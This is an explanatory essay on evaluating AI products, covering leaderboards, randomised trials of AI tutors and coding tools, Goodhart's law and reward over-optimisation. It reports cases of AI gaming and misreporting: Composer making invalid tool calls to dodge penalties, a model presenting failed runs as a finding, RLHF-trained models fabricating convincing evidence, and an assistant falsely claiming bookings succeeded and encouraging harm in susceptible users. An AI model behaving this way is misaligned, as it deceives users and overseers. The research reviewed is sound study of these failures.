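Both old scores broke the rule about comparing everyone assigned to each group. Arena assigned models at random, but the scores counted only sessions with a correction or an error, and the model affected which sessions had one. Many models moved on the bash ranking after the change. A company that measures how well its assistant handles complaints could make the same mistake, because a version that prevents the easy complaints will be left with the difficult ones.

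### The index since November 2026

On 18 November, Arena replaced the ranking with the Agent Arena Index. According to Arena, the index is an equal-weighted average of four signals: task completion (the new name for confirmed success), praise vs. complaint, steerability and bash reliability. It no longer includes tool hallucination. The guide gives two definitions of bash reliability, one based on failed commands and the other on the number of retries after a failure. The first fits the October change.

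Equal weights are still a choice about what matters. Three of the four signals depend on how users react, so they make up three-quarters of the index. Bash reliability makes up the other quarter, although only 41.1% of sessions in the launch data used bash. Someone who wants an agent to research and write documents might reasonably give bash reliability less weight.

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, covers 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) ranks first with a score of 1,487, 107 points ahead of second place. The scores don't come from pairwise votes, although they look like the ratings on Arena's chat leaderboards, so the 400-point formula can't convert that lead into a win rate. The score of 1,487 also can't be compared with August's +12.19%.

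The ranking also depends on which signal is used. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) leads with 1,346, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 1,338 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) with 1,334. If the index is a plain average on the same scale, Fable's other three signals must average about 1,537, so nearly all of its lead comes from praise, steerability and bash. Fable's median cost was $33.11 per task, compared with $8.38 for Sonnet. These figures give a team little reason to pay four times as much if it mainly cares whether users say the job is done, but the higher price might be justified for a team whose staff spend hours correcting an agent.

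## Does using the product leave people better off?

A team that pays four times as much for an AI agent because it saves staff time should check that it does. Approvals and praise don't show a product's impact, such as how much time it saves or how much more a student remembers in an exam.

An A/B test between two versions can't by itself show whether the product leaves people better off, because version B can beat version A even if both leave people worse off than they would be without the product. The company has to compare how people fare with the product and without it.

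People who stop using an AI product usually do the work another way, so the product's impact is its advantage over that alternative. If a company drops its AI support assistant, for example, staff will write the replies themselves or use a cheaper tool.

Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't show whether a product leaves people better off. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor, which a school district in Arizona introduced to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved more than 50 problems over the year scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the final test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is the difference between the middle of the group and about the 54th percentile. But the pupils who practised most may have scored higher because they were the keenest.

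### Developers who felt faster than they were

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they usually used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers had little effect on the result.

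Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) also stresses this gap between the developers' perceptions and METR's measurements. Perhaps supervising an AI is less tiring than writing code, so the time seems to pass faster. A survey asking these developers whether AI saved them time would have shown a speedup when they had in fact slowed down.

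The trial doesn't show that AI slows developers down in general. Its sixteen participants knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help than newcomers would, and the models they used are now several generations old. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 to see how the effect had changed, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) says the new data give an "unreliable signal".

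| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect, and selection probably made AI look less useful than it was. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Time also became harder to measure because some developers ran several AI agents at once.

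Leaving tasks out of a trial can make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 23%. If the developer keeps those 40 tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%, however carefully they randomise the rest.

METR (2026) concludes that AI tools were probably speeding up developers by late 2025, but that the data can't show by how much. Some developers reported very large speedups, which METR treats with caution after the first trial. A company is more likely to get a clean result if it runs its trial before staff depend on the product, for example by giving the product to a random half of its teams three months early.

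### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools already test what students know, so an AI tutor's impact is easier to measure than a writing assistant's. Even so, three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

In Sierra Leone, Google and its partner Fab AI asked teachers to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's assistant Gemini, in half of their weekly maths lessons for eight weeks (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low studied middle-school pupils who were behind in maths (*One Click Away*, 2026). Some year groups used the practice website Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial sessions. In the third trial, at the University of Maryland, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave some instructors a study assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could draw on their course materials (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI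 Tutor on Student Performance*).

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 | About 2,500 | 2,379 |
| Who got the tutor | 24 of 48 classrooms | 28 of 53 year groups | 15 of 30 instructors |
| Outcome | Maths test | Maths test | Final grade |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 (same course), −0.29 (all courses) |
| Uptake | 69% | 96% tried it, few used it much | About 15% tried it |

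If scores follow a bell curve, these effects would move the median student to about the 60th percentile in Sierra Leone, the 53rd in Tennessee and the 36th in Maryland when comparing sections of the same course.

The Sierra Leone result is promising but imprecise. Its p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true gain could be very small or very large. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* translates the gain into 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that pupils there normally gain only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, so the same gain would equal less time in a school system where pupils learn faster.

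In Tennessee, the control classes already used worksheets, small-group teaching and, in 14 of the 18 schools, other maths software. The new programme did slightly better, but its gains were similar to those expected from Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor. The median pupil messaged Khanmigo, the AI tutor, in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. To isolate Khanmigo's contribution, the trial would have needed another group that used Khan Academy with the tutor switched off.

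The Tennessee result also depends on which pupils the analysis includes. Pupils left the remedial sessions when their scores improved, and by the last term 40% of the sample had left. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis because dropping them would have removed the pupils who had improved most. The effect of 0.06 to 0.08 is therefore an average that includes many pupils who no longer used the programme. The estimated effect of a full year of participation was 0.14. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, chose to "anchor on" that figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. A school district deciding whether to offer the programme would learn more from the smaller figure, since some of its pupils would leave too.

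Even so, the programme may be good value at about $15 per pupil a year. Intensive human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations but often costs several thousand dollars. At $3,000, each hundredth of a standard deviation would cost $100, compared with about $2 for the Tennessee programme.

### Why did grades fall at the university?

The obvious explanation is that Maryland students used the assistant instead of thinking for themselves. They asked for information, explanations or solutions in 73.8% of their requests, for practice or test preparation in 11.3%, and for feedback on their own work in 0.7%. By default the assistant answered questions directly. Instructors could switch it to a mode that guided students towards the answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of term.

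This explanation is doubtful because so few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that about 15% of the students with access ever tried it, and about 40% of those had only one session. If it affected only the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 1.9 standard deviations to produce the average drop of 0.29 across all courses. That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, which is hard to believe when many of them used the chatbot only once.

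Something else must account for most of the drop. Instructors who had the assistant may have taught differently, or its official approval may have encouraged students to use other chatbots. Liu and colleagues say their results must be read in light of the wider AI environment. Students in the AI sections also took part less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes, by 0.90 standard deviations when compared with other sections of the same course. Chance is also a serious possibility. The trial randomised only 30 instructors, so a few strict graders in the AI group could have lowered its grades even if students had learned just as much. The estimate across all courses was not significant at the 5% level.

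So the contrast with Sierra Leone is weaker evidence about AI tutors than it looks. The two trials differed in the students' age, the subject, the teachers' role, the AI tutor and the outcome measured. Google reports that pupils used Guided Learning to build conceptual understanding in over 90% of conversations, but that could include requests for an explanation, so the figure can't be compared with Maryland's 73.8%.

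A trial that changes only the tutor's design is more informative. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one with about a thousand high-school maths students, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises:

| Version | Score on practice problems, with AI | Score on a later exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 tutor | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints instead of solutions | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

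Both rows are comparisons with students who had no AI. The ordinary tutor looks like a success when judged by practice scores but a failure when judged by exam scores. The version that gave hints did no detectable harm to exam scores, but it didn't detectably improve them either, even though students who used it more than doubled their practice scores.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes, with 7,200 students over three semesters. Students learned more, but their recorded course activity and course evaluations didn't change. A company that tracked only engagement and satisfaction would have concluded that the tools had no effect. Higher engagement doesn't guarantee more learning either, since the research brief *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* reports that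 adding human oversight improves engagement but not achievement.

### Chatbots and loneliness

Well-being is harder to measure than skill in mathematics, and people can choose how much time they spend with a chatbot. Both problems affect *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to conversations that were personal, non-personal or about anything the person liked. They then asked about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

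The random assignment supports comparisons among those nine groups, such as voice against text. The differences were small, and some seemed to depend on how much people used the chatbot. The clearer pattern was that people who used it longer each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less. But the researchers didn't randomise how long people used it, so long conversations may make people lonelier, or lonely people may have more reason to talk to a chatbot. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but it doesn't account for later changes, such as a relationship ending in the second week.

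The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT leaves people better or worse off than not using it. OpenAI could learn more about the effect of time spent using ChatGPT by showing its break reminders to a random half of users. If the reminders reduced long sessions, a later difference in loneliness between the halves would be evidence that the reminders caused it.

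### Judging finished work

A trial of a whole job can take months, so some evaluations judge only the finished work. For OpenAI's GDPval (2025), professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model at publication, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons, though today's models are much stronger.

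GDPval still measures preference, although its graders know the job better than most visitors to Arena. An expert may, for example, prefer a legal brief that would lose in court. The choice of tasks matters too. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object that GDPval's fields were chosen by their share of the economy instead of by where the strongest models will make the most difference. Their own test therefore leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and cybersecurity. That selection makes sense for tracking the best models, but an estate agency choosing an assistant would learn little from the results.

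Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria required of a human employee. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch would have rejected or revised the output on every task if an employee had submitted it. But the staff had already stopped testing models on making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got them right the first time, and they now partly automate that task.

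The newer models did not change the overall conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models on Epoch's index of general capability, so leading on benchmarks did not mean a model could do Epoch's work unsupervised.

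A model that can't replace an employee may still save one time. If a job takes h hours by hand, checking the model's draft takes r hours, and the draft is good enough with probability p, then

expected time = r + (1 − p) × h

assuming that a failed draft is useless and the employee starts again. The model saves time if p is greater than r/h. For a five-hour job with one hour of checking, it needs to succeed more than 20% of the time. At 60%, the average falls from five hours to three. Epoch's 65% can't be used as p, because it is the share of criteria met and not the share of acceptable drafts. The formula also assumes that the employee catches every bad draft, and one that slips through could cost far more than the time saved.

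### More output, but how much more benefit?

Many companies count what their staff produce with AI, such as the amount of code each engineer contributes. A rise in code may well mean that engineers get more done, but it doesn't show how much the extra work is worth. People tend to do the most valuable tasks first, so when AI makes work faster, some of the extra tasks will be ones that nobody thought were worth the time before.

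Suppose an engineer used to complete ten jobs a month, each worth $1,000 to the company. With AI, the engineer completes the same ten plus twenty more worth $100 each. Output triples, but its value rises by only 20%, from $10,000 to $12,000. If reviewing and maintaining the code from each extra job costs $150 in colleagues' time, the company ends up with $9,000, which is $1,000 less than before.

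METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey on AI use around March 2026. Surveys are cheap and can cover work that is hard to study in an experiment, but METR warns that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. The developers in its 2025 trial couldn't even tell whether AI had made them faster.

Counting correct answers can mislead in the same way. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that pupils should get three questions right in a row. More pupils reached three in a row, but the rule by itself did not improve their results on a later test. Combining the rule with an AI tutor produced the most encouraging results, although those gains were only marginally significant.

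### Cost, delay and other people

Small effects require large trials. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, a trial needs about 3,300 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.07 standard deviations, if researchers assign each student separately. Assigning whole classrooms requires more students, because classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar results. If a tenth of the variation in test scores is between classrooms, 1,763 students in 48 classrooms provide about as much information as 390 students assigned individually.

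By the time the results appear, the product may have changed. Data collection in Sierra Leone ended on 10 December 2025, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their trials, and the technical report followed in May 2026. Maryland's assistant used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in the autumn of 2025, and Liu and colleagues released the results in October 2026. Findings about how people behave may stay true for longer than findings about a model. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable increase in how often pupils messaged Khanmigo after Khan Academy made it open by default in January 2026, so a more capable tutor might also go unused.

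A trial can also test several models at once. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, to a human tutor, one of several AI tutors or no tutor. It found equivalent learning gains from AI and human tutoring. Researchers can add new models to a trial like this as long as they keep assigning some students to the comparison groups.

Whichever outcome a company measures, it will leave others out. METR measured time, but a developer might happily work more slowly if the work was less tiring. A maths test doesn't record whether a pupil has come to hate maths. A company can add a few measures of these other effects to its trial, preferably chosen in advance, and one should be how people manage when the product isn't available.

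Effects on people who don't use the product are the hardest to measure. Suppose an AI assistant writes job applications, and in a trial 12% of applicants who use it get an interview, compared with 10% of those who don't. If employers offer a fixed number of interviews, some of the users' extra interviews would otherwise have gone to other applicants. Once everyone uses the assistant, the advantage may disappear, while employers have longer letters to read.

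Effects on other people can also be good. A pupil who understands fractions may explain them to a friend, and if the friend is in the control group, the trial will underestimate the tutor's benefit. Bingley, Dietrichson and colleagues point out in *Helping the Many by Tutoring the Few* (2026) that most tutoring trials randomise students within schools and so miss any effect on classmates. Assigning whole classrooms or year groups, as the trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee did, captures more of these effects. To measure how the job application assistant affects other people, researchers would have to offer it to everyone in some towns and nobody in others, then count how many people in each town found work.

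## Why does a measure stop tracking quality once it is optimised?

A team that has chosen a measure, whether votes, return visits or exam results, will usually try to raise its score. It may release whichever version scores highest, or use the score as the reward for training a model. Both optimise the measure, and Goodhart's law predicts that the measure will then track quality less well. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause this: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

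### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a team tries 20 wordings of its assistant's instructions and releases the one that an LLM judge scores highest. That wording is probably better than average, but it was probably also luckier than average, for example because it got easy prompts, so its score overstates its quality.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the product outside the range in which a higher score meant higher quality. Among the answers a model normally writes, the longer ones may well be better because they cover more of the question. If the team keeps training the model to write longer answers, it may end up with 2,000-word answers to simple questions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions that models trained at OpenAI wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better. *Embedded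 Agency* (2019) points out that this problem doesn't appear in typical outputs, which makes it hard to anticipate from ordinary data.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a team changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect quality. Satisfied users often type "thanks", so a count of thanks may track satisfaction quite well. If the team then makes the assistant end every answer with "Did that help?", more users will type "thanks" even if the answers are no better.

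In adversarial Goodhart, someone else responds to the measure for their own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that when the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, people began to breed them. A model in training can respond to a reward in a similar way. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on signals from live users. It originally discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so Composer could learn both behaviours without planning to cheat.

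These mechanisms often occur together, but they call for different checks. Retesting the winning version on new prompts shows whether its score was partly luck. Reading the highest-scoring outputs can show that the product has begun producing unfamiliar kinds of output. An experiment that changes only the suspected cause can test whether it affects quality. Gaming is harder to rule out, because closing one loophole may leave another open.

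### How much of a selected gain is real?

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Let Q be a version's true quality, with average μ, and let E be random error that averages zero and is independent of Q. The team observes only the score

S = Q + E

If Q and E both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the best prediction of Q from S is a straight line through the average, whose slope is the covariance of Q and S divided by the variance of S. Because the error is independent of quality, the covariance is just the variance of Q. The variance of S is the sum of the two variances. So

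expected quality given score s = μ + (s − μ) × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, and on average half of any selected gain is real.

Suppose the 20 wordings have true pass rates that average 60%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The team tests each wording on its own random sample of 600 prompts, which adds random error of about 2 points. The best-scoring wording will score about 65.3% on average, but its true pass rate will be only about 62.6%. With 2,400 prompts per wording, the error halves to 1 point, and 80% of the best wording's measured lead over the 60% average is real. The same effect inflates a company's leaderboard score when it tests many private versions and publishes only the best result.

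Running the winning wording again on new prompts gives an unbiased estimate of its pass rate if the error is random. If the judge favours long answers and the winning wording produces them, the second score will also be too high.

This kind of error makes a gain smaller than it looks, but it doesn't make further selection harmful, because in the formula a higher score always implies higher expected quality. If true quality falls while the score rises, there must be another cause.

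### Errors with heavy tails

One possibility is that the errors don't follow a bell curve. When quality and error both follow one, with equal variance, a score 8 points above average most likely consists of about 4 points of each, because two moderate deviations are much more likely than one enormous one. But when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning it occasionally takes an extreme value, an extremely high score most likely comes from an answer of roughly average quality with a very large error.

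A hypothetical judge measures quality perfectly, except that a fault adds 20 points to one in every 1,000 answers, regardless of quality. Answer quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average quality of the highest-scoring answer.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's quality without the fault | Winner's quality with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
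| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Choosing from 100 answers works well because most sets of 100 contain no faulty score. With 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance of at least one faulty score, and the chosen answer is then often mediocre. A team that tested the judge on 100 answers would probably have missed the fault.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error in a score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of the answers that pass falls back towards that of a randomly picked answer as the required score rises without limit. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper bound, expected quality keeps rising instead. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the errors follow a power law (a type of heavy-tailed distribution) with a heavier tail than quality,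 score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed too. The favourable result also assumes that error and quality are independent, which they say is probably false for real reward models. Flattery, for example, may raise an answer's score while lowering its quality.

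### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Asking people to judge the output at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold-standard" model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold-standard model.

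They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that it tends to write high-scoring answers. To measure how far either method had moved the outputs, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. With d for its square root, these curves fitted the gold-standard reward:

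best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly optimisation raises the true reward at first, and β how quickly that benefit shrinks. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the gain has disappeared, and beyond it the answers are worse than the original model's. The proxy's own score keeps rising past the peak, so a team watching only that score would see steady progress. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

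Larger proxies and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point worked no better than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. They attribute the eventual fall in true reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, because simple noise would have left it rising.

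The experiment covers only part of the problem because it measures how far a proxy departs from the model used to train it, and that model is an imperfect guide to what people want.

### Newer models and rubric rewards

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

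√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence from the original model. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, optimising harder brings no further benefit and may do harm. More data raises the limit, but slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

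They tested the formula on prompts from Arena. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model instead of human raters as the gold standard. That model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had up to 4 billion. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

Rubrics spell out what a good answer must contain, which might make them harder to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to encourage. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with either a weak or a strong language model checking its answers against the rubric's criteria. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the same answers against the same criteria.

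With the weak checker, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Of the medical criteria that the weak checker newly marked as met, the panel unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong checker, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion required an answer to say that a drug should be taken with food and without alcohol, the checker might accept an answer that mentioned only the food.

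A better checker didn't solve the whole problem. In the medical run with the strong checker, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Their ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why:

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
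|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded things an answer should contain, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding faults or being verifiably correct. Facts that belong in an answer are easy to list, but listing every way an answer can be misleading or tedious is almost impossible. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

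This is good evidence that a model can score better on a rubric while writing worse answers, but the panel consisted of language models, which may miss the same flaws. The researchers also ran each training setup only once and did not test whether rewriting the rubrics would have prevented the decline.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall when it tested rubric-trained models on material unlike their training data. To counter this, it hides randomly selected criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. The two approaches can work together, but neither helps with a quality that nobody thought to include in the rubric.

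### Training a model to win approval

When people supply the reward, training may also teach a model to exploit their mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of, on tasks with known answers so they could compare approval with correctness. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs.

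Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Correctness barely changed after training, but approval rose. The last two columns show how often people accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, points | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
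|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple automatic tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programming model wrote faulty code that was harder to read and often passed every test the students thought of.

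These results now look like weak evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the passages short. In about 86% to 88% of the examples, the model received too little text to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it.

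Chandna and colleagues repeated the Arena-votes experiment with the full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy barely improved, so most of the gain came from the full passages. They did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the other two experiments. Wen's team told them that the limited information was part of the design, since real raters often can't check everything either.

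The raters in the original study did accept more wrong answers, and Chandna and colleagues agree that training on approval can reward misleading people. But the original experiment shows what happens when neither the model nor its grader has the information needed to be right. Some products are in that position, such as a support assistant that can't see a customer's order and is trained on ratings customers give before the parcel arrives. It can raise its score by sounding reassuring, but it has no way to be accurate.

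### Feedback from susceptible users

Users reveal a lot more about themselves in conversation with a model than paid raters usually do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how a model might use this information. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

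In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. They gave good ratings when it encouraged them, so it learned to do that.

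The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, and encouraged harmful behaviour in them while still giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Reading a few conversations might not reveal the problem either, because a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none from the susceptible users.

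Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, and stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

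The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find susceptible users, if they exist and it can recognise them, but not how many real people would reward harmful advice. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) also used simulated people and found a similar trade-off in tasks such as sales and social media posts. Training models to win over an audience improved performance slightly and sharply increased deception.

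*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict when people would react to a message with a heart, then trained versions of a chatbot with no, moderate or heavy weight on that prediction. In an A/B test on real users, with at least a million prompts per version, more weight produced more hearts. The heavily optimised version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. The main effect was on the chatbot's personality, so the extra hearts may have had little to do with how useful the answers were.

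### When optimising an imperfect measure works

A measure can be flawed and still improve a product. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward rose before it fell. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, the reward model was trained on ordinary Arena votes, with all their biases, but using it in training still made the answers much more accurate. Cursor kept training Composer on user signals after fixing the loopholes. According to daily.dev, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These figures are close to the signals Cursor was optimising, so they are weaker evidence that the code improved.

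The grader must be able to tell good outputs from bad ones most of the time. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, overall quality fell about half as much with the strong checker as with the weak one. In Chandna and colleagues' experiment, giving the reward model the full passages probably contributed to the better result. A team with a limited budget may therefore gain more from a better grader than from a longer training run.

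The optimisation also has to stay within the range where the score is informative. Choosing between two versions rarely pushes a product far outside that range, but thousands of training steps can. Collecting new votes on the model's latest outputs extends the range. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a training run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the true reward. This estimate assumes the reward models are equally good in every round. New reward models also don't correct errors that the raters keep making.

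The team also needs to know when to stop training, which the training score can't show. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak checker, the training score was highest at or near the end. On HealthBench, which played no part in the training, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A team that tracked a separate measure like this could have kept the version from step 200. But if the team compares dozens of saved versions on that measure and picks the best, it is optimising that measure too. It should then test the chosen version on prompts it has not used before.

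## How can a preference leaderboard be gamed?

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on Arena (then called LMArena), enough for second place. That score came from an "experimental chat version" that was different from the model people could download.

Testers soon complained that Maverick did worse elsewhere than its ranking suggested. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena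 then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

Meta had not clearly broken a rule. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta had not told readers that the free model might score differently. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, says in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

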